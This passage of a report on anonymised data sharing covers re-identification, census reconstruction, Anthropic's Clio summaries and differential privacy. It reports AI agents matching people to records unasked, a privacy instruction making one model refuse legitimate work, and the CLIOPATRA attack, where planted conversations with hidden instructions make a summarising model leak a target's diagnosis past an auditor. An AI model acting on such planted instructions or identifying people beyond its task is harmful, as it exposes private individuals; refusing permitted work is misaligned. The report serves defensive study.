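| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 identified someone in about three-quarters of the cases in which nobody had asked it to. It needed to combine the two tables to relate reviews to spending, and one way to combine them is to work out which rows describe the same person.

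The test made such accidents more likely than they would be in many real projects. The researchers kept only scenarios in which the ordinary question needed both tables, and they gave the models just ten rows each, with no near-duplicates to confuse them. A university that analyses a single file offline has no second table to match it with. But many recipients want shared data so that they can combine it with their own.

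Suppose a retailer receives "anonymous" survey responses under an agreement that says it "shall not attempt to re-identify any individual". An analyst asks an agent whether dissatisfied customers spend less. The agent reports that they do, and adds that response 7 seems to come from a customer in the retailer's own database. The analyst made no attempt to identify anyone, so the retailer has arguably kept its promise, but it now has a named customer's survey answers. Even if the agent leaves the match out of its answer, the match may still be in its logs.

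A ban on attempts to re-identify people made sense when linking records took planning, because nobody wrote a matching algorithm by accident. An AI agent can re-identify someone even when the analyst didn't intend it. An agreement that covers only deliberate attempts doesn't specify what the retailer must do with the match.

An instruction to protect privacy considerably reduced the rate of unrequested matches, to 7% for Claude 4.5, 5% for o4-mini and zero for GPT-5. It also made the models somewhat worse at the ordinary analysis, and Claude 4.5's average task-completion score fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The side effects were greater when the user asked about a particular person. Claude 4.5's score then fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate work.

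### Where a model helps

Suppose the hospital's table had a column for occupation, and someone at the university found a school's staff list online. The list gives one person's birthday as "27/1/64" and job as "runs the learning centre", while the hospital's table has "27 Jan 1964" and "librarian". A language model can recognise that these probably describe the same person, convert the dates and write code to join the tables. It can also read the nurse's notes and search for orchid judges. But once the two tables have the same columns in the same format, a simple database query finds the matches in seconds. That step doesn't require AI, and Sweeney found Weld without it.

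Phone location records with no names attached often reveal where the phone spends its nights and its working days. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) built a system that starts from such records. It first divides the map into small squares and uses simple arithmetic to find the busiest ones at night and during office hours. AI agents then look up the addresses and check a Swiss building register to see whether the home is a house or a block of flats. They search directories, company websites and social media for a resident who works at the right place, and stop if the evidence is too weak.

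The researchers tested the system on 43 volunteers in Switzerland. It named 19 people and was right about 18 of them. Each target took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, which is about $5.35 per correct identification. In 2007 a researcher tried something similar with 172 drivers and an online telephone directory, and named about 5% of them.

The researchers simulated the volunteers' movements around their real home and work addresses, which probably made those addresses easier to find than in real life. Half of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, and 33 of the 43 appeared by name on a company website. The researchers had searched for each person themselves and judged 25 identifiable. The agents found 18 of those 25, so they saved labour but did not outperform a careful manual search.

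Other attacks on location data need no language model. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) describes an attack on a public file of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. The file's publishers had hidden the city and the dates. The researchers identified the city as Nagoya by comparing the file's crowded and empty areas with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They worked out the dates from public holidays, including a rare one on a Tuesday, and confirmed them with a sharp drop in activity on the day of a typhoon. They named nobody, but anyone can now look up the places each person visited.

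Location data also shows that far more people can be unique in a dataset than an attack can re-identify. Thees and colleagues cite a well-known finding that knowing where someone was at four points in time is enough to single out 95% of people in a file of 1.5 million phone users. Yet according to *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), the best of seven attacks tested on real datasets re-identified only 20% of people.

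For transactions, the strongest recent method is again a specialised one. In *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching across fully encrypted domains*, Somin, Erhardt and colleagues (2025) match accounts on different platforms by the timing of their bursts of activity. They report an AUC, the chance that a true pair of accounts ranks above a false one, of 0.78 across 500 marketplaces with over 250,000 daily traders. This is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but with thousands of candidates, many false pairs would still rank above the true one. A match would also link two accounts without naming their owner.

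Re-identifying someone from DNA depends mainly on access to a reference database. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a genealogy database covering about 2% of a population is enough to find a third cousin or closer relative of nearly anyone. Getting from that relative to the right person requires research in family trees and public records, which a search agent might speed up. Re-identification is much harder without such a database. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* reports low success in matching photographs to genomes, even when the attacker knew the person's true physical traits and did not have to infer them from a picture.

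Some institutions share embeddings of DNA sequences instead of the sequences themselves. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the sequences and compares them with a panel of candidates, which the attacker must have. The risk depends on which parts of the genome the institution releases and whether the attacker knows their positions in it.

### Brain scans that nobody can look up

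The best recent argument against treating every unique record as identifiable comes from *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, November 2026), which rated 34 types of data, from raw scans to summary tables. Its 26 authors made separate judgements of how easily someone could tell one person's data from another's and how easily they could find out who the person was. Small groups then met online to settle doubtful cases.

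They put only one type in the highest category: raw structural MRI and CT scans, from which software can reconstruct a face. They called 20 types "distinctive", meaning that the data can set a person apart but offers no obvious way to find their name. A map of the connections in someone's brain, for example, may be as individual as a fingerprint, but there is no public database of such maps with names attached. The other 13 types were unlikely either to set a person apart or to lead to a name.

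From these ratings, the experts concluded that 38% to 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions, subject to safeguards. The lower figure includes only the 13 low-likelihood types out of 34. The higher figure also includes ten "distinctive" types with borderline scores for telling people apart.

Even for faces, re-identification gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Pernet and colleagues cite a test on 182 people in which commercial software matched up to 98% of faces reconstructed from MRI scans to the right photograph, but everyone's photograph was among the candidates. In another study, which used scans with the face removed, the estimated success rate was 9.6% with 157 candidates and 0.03% with 865,000.

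An expert rating like this brings together scattered evidence and helps a sharer decide which data needs most attention, but it does not measure how often an attack would succeed. The final discussion groups had only four to seven members each, and the lead author recruited the first participants, who then suggested colleagues. Many participants work with such data and have an interest in sharing it. The percentages count types of data, so they do not mean that up to 67% of brain-imaging datasets are safe. The experts warn that a low rating does not mean zero risk and that ratings may need revision as methods and reference databases change.

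The ratings also hold only if the scans show no visible abnormality, such as a tumour, and the sharer has removed identifying details from the files. They do not cover the spreadsheet of ages, occupations and diagnoses that usually comes with the images. A recipient who cannot recognise anyone from a brain map may still be able to identify people by giving that spreadsheet to a search agent.

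## Can individuals be recovered from statistics and summaries?

A recipient who has enough statistics can use them to recover information about individuals. Two totals may be enough to work out one person's salary, and a large set of tables can reveal many of the records behind it. Summaries written by a language model can also reveal personal information, because the model may repeat something from one person's text. People who share data often overlook both risks, and statistical offices have long applied looser rules to tables than to records.

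### From subtraction to reconstruction

In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000 a year. Its internal reports show that there are six engineers, and that the five in the product team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both sets of figures can subtract one total from the other and learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The published total therefore fails the board's No Inference criterion, but only for people who can get the internal figures.

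Repeated releases create the same problem. Suppose a hospital tells a university each month how many of its patients have epilepsy. If the count rises from 14 to 15 and the only change that month was one new patient, anyone who knows who that patient is can tell that they have epilepsy.

Reconstruction extends subtraction to whole tables. Each published count is an equation about the underlying records, and with enough equations only one set of records fits. Suppose the invented hospital decides not to send any rows about its five women, and publishes these counts instead:

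| Postcode | Born 1960–62 | Born 1963–65 | Born 1966–69 | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4023 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Breast cancer, all postcodes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No count combines postcode, birth year and diagnosis, but the last column shows that exactly one person in 4021 born in 1960–65 has breast cancer. The bottom row shows that nobody born in 1960–62 has it, so the patient was born in 1963–65. Only one woman in 4021 was born in those years, so she must be the patient. Someone who knows Edith Frost's postcode and birth year, and that she is one of the five, now knows her diagnosis for certain. With the hospital's k=5 table, the same person could only narrow her record down to five rows.

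Real tables involve far more unknowns, so a computer has to solve the equations. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) summarises a general theorem that the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003, which says that an attacker can rebuild a confidential database with very little error if its holder publishes many statistics that do not follow from one another. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues conclude in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) that a release which accurately supports any number of analyses is mathematically equivalent to the original data. An agreement that lets a recipient run unlimited queries on a database and get exact answers may therefore let them reconstruct the records, even if the records are never transferred.

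### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested whether individuals could be recovered from the statistics it published from its 2010 census. It had released individual records only as a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. But it had also published tables for single census blocks, some of which had one resident. Besides aggregation, the main protection for these tables was swapping, which exchanges the locations of some households before the records are tabulated.

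In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of published tables. For each census block, optimisation software searched for a list of residents, with each person's sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not), that would produce the published counts. The only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, can be described without software. One table shows that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic.

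The researchers then checked whether a different list could have produced the same counts. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, no other list could. An outsider can run this check on the published tables alone, so they can tell which blocks they have reconstructed exactly. But for people over 21, the guarantee covers age ranges rather than exact ages. It also applies to the records after swapping, which differ from some people's real answers.

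The Bureau could compare the results with those real answers. Nationwide, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched a person in the same block on sex, age range, race and ethnicity. When exact age was used instead of age range, 46.6% matched.

The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers linked them by block, sex and age to consumer data bought from four companies around 2010. This produced 166 million links between a named person and a race and ethnicity, and 68 million of them (41%) were correct. The consumer data was often wrong about where people lived. When the researchers used an accurate list of names, addresses and ages from the census itself, 209 million of 268 million links (78%) were correct.

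### How much of this was guessing?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared an earlier version of these results with random guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Together, these guesses would match about 40.9% of the time (0.526 × 0.778), close to the 46.48% the Bureau had reported.

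They also pointed out that the Bureau matched more people in large blocks than in small ones, although reconstruction should work best in small blocks. Chance matches are more common in large blocks because these probably contain someone of any given age and sex. In blocks of fewer than ten people, however, their random guesses were right about age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% of people on all four details.

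Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a similar comparison by guessing race and ethnicity from the majority in each block. The Bureau's later figures support this criticism of the national totals. With the consumer data, guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 76 million people, 8 million more than the reconstruction got right.

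Other critics questioned the reconstruction itself. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, warned against treating an accurate reconstruction as proof that someone can name the people in it. They also argued that traditional protections can prevent reconstruction if agencies use them properly, and that the size of the area for which an agency releases exact counts matters more than the method.

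The Bureau's researchers, Jarmin and colleagues, replied that a correct guess about someone is not necessarily a breach. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified only as white in 2020, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, whether or not she answered the census. Like the EDPB, the researchers count as a breach only what an attacker learns because a person's own record is in the data.

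Abowd and colleagues applied this idea to people for whom guessing from the neighbours should fail. They selected people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, and who were the only person there of their sex and age range. They also kept only blocks with a single possible reconstruction. The table shows how often each method gave the right race and ethnicity when it gave an answer:

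| Method | With consumer data | With an accurate list |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common race and ethnicity in the block | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Reconstruction | 95.4% | 95.2% |

With the accurate list, the attack was right about 2.3 million of the 2.4 million people it linked. The 3.4 million figure in the paper's abstract is the size of the whole group, including people the attack could not link.

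This is a convincing reply to the argument from chance. The reconstruction revealed little about most Americans that an attacker could not have guessed from their neighbours, but for people who differed from their neighbours, it revealed an answer they had given in confidence. These people most need the protection, but they have little effect on a national average because there are relatively few of them.

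Muralidhar's objection is also weaker than it appears, because the Bureau showed that only one solution exists for the 97 million people in the exactly reconstructed blocks. Elsewhere, several solutions may fit, but an attacker can still work out which records to trust. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* describes how to do this by running the reconstruction many times and counting how often each record appears. A record that appears in every run is much more likely to be right than one that appears in a tenth of them.

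The point about small areas is better supported. The attack depended on exact counts for single blocks, which the Bureau publishes because states use them to draw voting districts. Traditional protections would have made the data much less useful. Even when the researchers swapped half of all homes to new locations, reconstruction was still right for more than three-quarters of the people it linked in the vulnerable group. Leaving out small counts under the 1980 census rules would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables for redistricting. For 2020 the Bureau chose differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts under a mathematical limit.

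The harm from these attacks is harder to judge than their accuracy. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that the census asks for basic facts that are often available elsewhere, and that no outsider would spend so much effort to get them. Abowd and colleagues reply that similar attacks could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but their experiment covered only race and ethnicity.

### Little evidence on AI and statistical tables

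There is very little evidence that language models improve reconstruction from tables. The census attack used conventional optimisation software, and the researchers have published their code. The closest experiment with language models is the Netflix test by Ko, Jeong and colleagues, but their agents matched existing records rather than rebuilding them from counts.

A model could plausibly help someone without the expertise turn 34 sets of tables into equations, which would weaken Ruggles and Van Riper's argument about effort. A search agent might also find the second report that makes a subtraction possible, which is the only difficult step in the salary example. But no model can extract information that the counts do not contain. If two sets of records fit the counts equally well, any choice between them has to rely on background knowledge about the population, which is the kind of guessing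 the critics described.

### How Clio summarises conversations

A company can also share written summaries of what people have said. Anthropic does this with conversations between users and its model Claude, using a system that *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced under that name. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights.

In Clio, a model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out personal information. Software converts the answers into embeddings, groups those with similar meanings, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A second model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each remaining group. An automated auditor scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. A reader might learn that many people asked for help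 with school mathematics, but would not see any of their conversations.

In 2026 Anthropic ran studies for three outside teams, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each using about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that staff checked every description of a group of conversations before sharing it. The company gave the descriptions to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. However, they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive wording from the software.

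Subtraction can also reveal hidden counts in Clio's output. In an example from Anthropic, a group contains 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Hiding the "high" category does not conceal its count, because the one remaining conversation must belong to it. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or small group, or exposes an organisation's confidential activity.

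### An attack with planted conversations

Clio relies on language models to follow its privacy instructions, but those models also read whatever users have typed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker, who already knows a few facts about a target, plants conversations that resemble the target's. If Clio groups them with the target's conversation, hidden instructions in the planted text tell the summarising model to include the target's private details. The planted conversations also make the group look large, so a minimum group size no longer guarantees that it contains many real people.

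The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection, and tested the attack on 100 targets. The attacker knew each target's age, sex and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. A model that guessed from these facts, without seeing any summaries, named the right disease for 22% of targets.

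When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack identified the correct disease for 34% of targets when simple software searched the summaries and 39% when another language model read them. These figures include guesses the attacker made when the summaries revealed nothing. A more cautious version named a disease only if it appeared in the right summary. It answered for 17% of targets and was always correct. The study's headline figure of "up to 65%" comes from the cautious attack on a version of Clio that used Alibaba's Qwen models.

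More knowledge about the target helped the attacker, while more conversations from other people made the attack much harder:

| Conversations in the sample | Symptoms known | Targets for whom the cautious attack gave an answer, with Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

The 2% in the last row is two people out of 100, and both answers were correct. The researchers did not test samples as large as those in Anthropic's studies for outside groups.

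Across four families of models, the attack extracted a disease from 163 summaries, and the automated auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and only common medical details. But an attacker who already knows the target's age, sex and symptoms doesn't need a name. The researchers also made a version of the attack whose summaries looked less suspicious, judged by the personal details left in the text, but they did not test it on human reviewers.

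Annamalai and colleagues say that when they reported the risk to Anthropic, the company acknowledged it, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In a later appendix, Anthropic called planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An outsider would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and the planted text would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review.

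Sampling is the strongest of these defences. Suppose a study includes one conversation in 1,000 and drops groups smaller than 50. The attacker would need to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. The CLIOPATRA experiments always included the target, so their success rates do not estimate the risk to an ordinary Claude user.

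The researchers' best counterargument is that a dishonest researcher could pass the study's details to a friend, who would then plant conversations. Anthropic considered these two people only separately, as an outsider who plants conversations without knowing the study and a researcher who can influence only its design. The Imperial College team worked only from finished summaries, so its failure to identify anyone is only weak evidence that this attack would fail.

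Another organisation's exposure to such an attack depends on who can add text to its data. A retailer that summarises customer messages has to accept text from strangers, whereas only staff can write in a hospital's nursing notes. Even without an attack, the first stage of Clio kept more personal detail than its instructions allowed. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, included the person's age in 22% of its short answers about the test conversations and the disease in 49%. Clio does not publish these answers, but a hospital that used a similar prompt to summarise each patient's notes would be sending those summaries to the recipient.

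## What does differential privacy guarantee that anonymisation does not?

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the use of that person's data in a release. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows or later finds out. Deleting identifiers or reaching k-anonymity with k=5 provides no such limit, because both work only if the sharer guessed correctly what attackers could know. Differential privacy also has drawbacks: it adds random errors to the results, it suits statistics much better than text, and a sharer can set the limit so loosely that it means little.

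### The definition

Anonymity is a property of data, while differential privacy is a property of the procedure that turns records into a release. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) explain it by comparing an imaginary world where a person's data is in the dataset with one where the person lives off-grid and nobody has data about them. A procedure is differentially private if every possible result is about as likely in both worlds.

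More exactly, a procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible results. The symbols mean the following:

- Pr is a probability. It comes from random noise that the procedure adds, and not from any doubt about the data.
- S can be any outcome, such as "the published count is 16 or more".
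- ε (epsilon), the privacy parameter, sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. The number e is about 2.718, so ε = 0.1 allows a ratio of 1.1 and ε = 1 a ratio of 2.7.
- δ (delta) is an allowance for rare failures, and it should be tiny.

The size of δ matters because a failure can expose a person's entire record. A procedure that picks one of 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's full record can satisfy the definition if δ is just above 1 in 10,000. Anyone sharing data therefore needs a δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

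The hospital's k=5 table of five women does not satisfy the definition for any ε. The table always has a row with breast cancer if Edith Frost's record is in the data, and never has one if her record is missing. The two probabilities are 1 and 0, and 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 is false for every ε. A larger k would not help, since any release of exact figures has the same problem. Only a release with some randomness can have similar probabilities with and without her record.

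### Noise on one count

Take the hospital that tells a university each month how many of its patients have epilepsy. This month the true figure is 15 if a certain new patient has epilepsy and 14 if not. The standard way to protect a count, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random number that is usually close to zero. The probability density of adding the number x is

(ε / 2) × e^(−ε|x|)

Suppose that ε = 1 and the hospital publishes 16.2. The noise was 1.2 if the true count is 15, and 2.2 if it is 14. Noise of 1.2 is e^(−1.2) / e^(−2.2) = e, or about 2.7, times as likely as noise of 2.2. A published figure of 13 would be e times as likely if the true count were 14 as it would be if the count were 15. No published figure can be more than e times as likely under one count as under the other, because the two counts differ by only 1.

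A result's sensitivity is the largest change one person can make to it, and more sensitive results need more noise. One patient changes a count by 1 but could change total spending by thousands of euros. The hospital must therefore cap each patient's contribution to a total and choose the cap without looking at the data.

The noise on a count is smaller than 3/ε in 95% of cases, which means an error of up to 3 patients at ε = 1, 30 at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 at ε = 10. At ε = 10, the university could therefore round the figure and get the exact count more than 99% of the time.

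### What an attacker can learn

Bayes' rule converts this ratio into a limit on knowledge. An attacker's odds after seeing a release equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the release is if the person is in the data. With δ = 0 that ratio is at most e^ε, so

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

Suppose an attacker knows every other record and gives a person a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the data, which is odds of 1 to 999. At ε = 1 the odds rise to at most 2.718 / 999, a probability of about 0.3%. The last column of the table starts from an even chance instead:

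| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and an actual attack may achieve much less. But at ε = 10, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker going from almost no idea to near-certainty.

If a search agent finds a patient's forum post about visiting the clinic, this auxiliary information may raise the attacker's starting point from 1 in 1,000 to 50%. Differential privacy cannot prevent that, but the release can still multiply the odds by no more than e^ε, whether the attacker's knowledge came from a search, a stolen file or a model's training data.

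### Better models and repeated releases

The limit also holds for any analysis that a recipient runs on the release without going back to the records, a property called closure under post-processing. Any conclusion that a program reaches corresponds to a set of published results that would lead to it, and the formula already covers every set. The limit therefore applies to a language model released in 2030. A hospital that publishes noisy counts does not have to predict what such a model could do, as it would if it relied on the legal test of "means reasonably likely to be used".

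Each further release from the same data weakens the protection. If two releases each allow a ratio of e^ε, together they allow e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), so the ε values add up. The δ values add up too. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1. If the hospital publishes its epilepsy count every month at ε = 1, a patient who stays on the list all year has a total ε of 12. The protection is weaker because the university can average the monthly figures and cancel out much of the noise.

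Sharers therefore treat the total ε as a budget. Managing it is easy if they plan all the statistics in advance. If they answer recipients' queries as they arrive, they have to forecast demand, and Near and Darais note that the system must refuse new queries once the budget runs out. This is a serious practical constraint on an agreement that promises a university five years of access.

### How two k-anonymous tables expose one patient

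There is no similar rule for adding up k-anonymity. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the example of two hospitals in the same city that each publish a table of patients. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently visited both. The rows that fit her are:

| Release | Matching rows | Conditions in those rows |
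|---|---|---|
| First hospital, k=4 | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (twice) |
| Second hospital, k=6 | 6 | AIDS, tuberculosis (twice), flu, cancer (twice) |

AIDS is the only condition on both hospitals' lists, so the employer now knows why the patient went. Each hospital met its own anonymisation standard without needing to know that the other had published data.

The attack only works if the tables list exact conditions, which is normal because researchers want them, and the employer can tell which group Alice falls into. When Ganta and colleagues tried it on two census databases, it also worked against two stricter versions of k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness. ℓ-diversity requires a variety of sensitive values within each group, while t-closeness requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table.

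The researchers point out that nobody designed these methods for independent releases about the same people, so they do not call the result a flaw. That distinction does little to help organisations that share data. Hospitals cannot keep track of every other body that publishes data about their patients, and their agreements rarely require them to.

Suppose instead that each hospital had published noisy counts, with ε = 1 for any change to one patient's record. Together, the two releases could multiply the employer's odds about Alice's condition by at most e², or about 7.4. If only one hospital had done this, its release could multiply those odds by at most a further e, or about 2.7, but it would not limit what the other hospital's exact table revealed.

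### The same ε can mean different risks

Few real projects can work with an ε as low as 1. According to Near and Darais, experts agree that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, but many deployments use values as high as 20. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (2026), an interview with two researchers at Lausanne University Hospital, mentions that values of 5 to 10 are common for getting useful results. At these values, the odds table shows almost no guaranteed protection.

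*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that judging risk from a single ε is often too pessimistic, because ε describes the most revealing results a procedure could produce, even if they almost never occur. The paper instead uses a curve, f, that describes the procedure as a whole.

The function f describes how well an attacker who knows every other record can tell whether a particular record was included. The attacker can make two mistakes, flagging a record that was absent and missing one that was present. For each rate of false flags, f gives the lowest possible rate of misses. For example, if f(0.01) = 0.91, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of absent records must miss at least 91% of those present.

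The researchers prove that the same curve limits three other attacks:

chance of success with the release ≤ 1 − f(chance of success without it)

If an attacker could guess a patient's diagnosis 1% of the time without the release, the release can raise that chance to at most 1 − 0.91 = 0.09, or 9%. The same formula applies to singling out a record, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a whole record, whereas earlier methods needed a separate calculation for each and gave inconsistent answers. The researchers treat singling out as re-identification, although they acknowledge that someone who singles out a record still has to find the name.

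They applied the formula to the state-level statistics from the 2020 US census, for which ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows the most that each method says the release could add to an attacker's chance of success:

| Method | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| Standard conversion from ε | More than 99 percentage points |
| A more detailed earlier method | 73 points |
| Kulynych and colleagues | 52 points |

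The census result is better than it looked, but an increase of 52 points is still too large to be reassuring. The result also doesn't show that every release with a similar ε is safer than it looks. For one noisy count at ε = 10, the pessimistic reading is right, because anyone can usually recover the true count by rounding. The census used a different kind of noise, and for nearly all the results it could produce, the probability ratio between the two worlds is far below e^10.6.

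A sharer can use the formula to calculate the least noise that keeps an attacker's extra success within a chosen limit, rather than picking an ε and hoping that it is low enough. Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise than the earlier method for the same limit. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, to recognise whether a text was positive or negative. With the attacker's gain limited to 15 points under both methods, the new calculation raised the model's accuracy from 52%, barely better than guessing, to 70%.

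A careless or dishonest sharer can also misuse the method, because the permitted increase depends on what the attacker could guess beforehand, and the sharer supplies that baseline. The researchers contrast a marketer, who guesses a patient's HIV status from how common HIV is, with a journalist, who looks up the patient first. Search agents let a marketer do a journalist's research for a few dollars per person, so a baseline that ignores public information is now hard to defend. A sharer can avoid choosing a baseline by using the largest increase over all possible baselines, as in the census table.

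SYNTHIA also reports that releases with ε as high as 100 often withstand practical attacks. This is useful evidence, but only about attacks people have already tried, and the main reason to choose differential privacy over anonymisation is that it also protects against later ones.

### Reading a stated ε

The choice of δ can make the same release look better or worse. Some kinds of noise have their own privacy parameter, ρ, which the sharer converts into ε and δ. In an example from Near and Darais, the same noise, with ρ = 0.1, has ε = 1.45 if the sharer picks δ = 0.01 and ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. They recommend δ = 10⁻⁵ for most conversions and advise sharers to report the original parameter too, so that others can redo the calculation.

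*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent $\varepsilon$* (2026) warns that a sharer can choose δ to obtain a smaller ε. Its main case is the 2020 census release for redistricting, which had a reported ε of 19.61. Taken literally, that figure would let an attacker's odds rise by a factor of more than 300 million. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues for a short summary that ranks procedures correctly and represents common ones accurately, which a single pair of ε and δ does not do. Experts interviewed in *We Need a Standard* (2025) named nine kinds of information that should accompany a claim of differential privacy, including the parameters, the mechanism and the unit it protects.

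### What the guarantee protects

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in "one person's data", but software often treats each row as the unit. Near and Darais consider the choice of unit in many ways more important than ε. If a taxi company protects single trips, nobody can tell whether a customer took a particular trip, but the pattern of all their trips may still reveal where they live and work.

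Protecting each visit can be much weaker than protecting each patient. If the hospital protects each visit with a seemingly strict ε of 0.5, a patient with 20 visits has a total ε of up to 20 × 0.5 = 10, because the ratios for the visits multiply and so their ε values add up. The hospital can instead protect all of a patient's visits together by counting at most five per patient, for example, and adding five times as much noise. A limit that resets every month is weaker because it doesn't protect habits that repeat from month to month.

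The guarantee is also weaker for related people. If five members of a family are in the data and share an inherited condition, the privacy loss for the family can be up to five times ε, the limit for one person.

### Errors in the software

The formula describes an ideal procedure, and actual software can fall short of it. The draft guidelines include these examples:

| Error | How it reveals something | Remedy |
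|---|---|---|
| Listing only the categories that occur | A category's presence shows that somebody is in it | Fix the categories in advance and publish noisy zeros too |
| Rounding by the computer | Small noise added to a very large number can vanish | Use well-tested software |
| Visible running times or error messages | A query can run slowly, or fail, only if a certain person is in the data | Hide these signals or restrict queries |
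| Exact statistics from the same data | The noise does nothing to protect them | Assess the exact release separately |
| A breach of the original records | The thief does not need the noisy version | Secure or delete the originals |

The first error is easy to make with the eight invented patients. Only Oscar Pike has epilepsy. If the hospital adds noise to its patient count for each diagnosis but lists only diagnoses that occur, the epilepsy line appears because of him, however much noise is added to the count.

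Ready-made software is safer than a custom program, but it can still have errors. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) found that existing libraries understated how much one person could change a result and so added too little noise. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) found that researchers had also long misused the classical formula for bell-curve noise, which does not deliver the stated guarantee when ε is large.

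NIST published the final guidelines (Near, Darais et al., 2025) in March 2025. It said the revision made the draft's language more precise, and that there was still "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

Organisations that share data can make the mistake of adding the noise too late. It protects patients only from people who see the results afterwards. If a hospital sends its records to a university, and the university adds noise before publishing a paper, this limits what readers can learn about any one patient but not what the university can learn. To limit both, the hospital has to add the noise before sharing the data, or keep the records and answer queries with noise added. In the strictest version, the local model, each person adds noise before handing over any data, so nobody has to trust the collector, but the errors are much larger. Apple uses this version to measure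 the popularity of emojis, and it works only for the most popular ones.

### True conclusions about groups

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing correct conclusions about someone. If noisy statistics show that most patients on a certain drug develop a rash, an insurer can infer that Karl Lund, who takes the drug, probably will too. The insurer would reach the same conclusion if his record had never been in the data. The inference may still harm him, and he cannot prevent it by refusing to take part.

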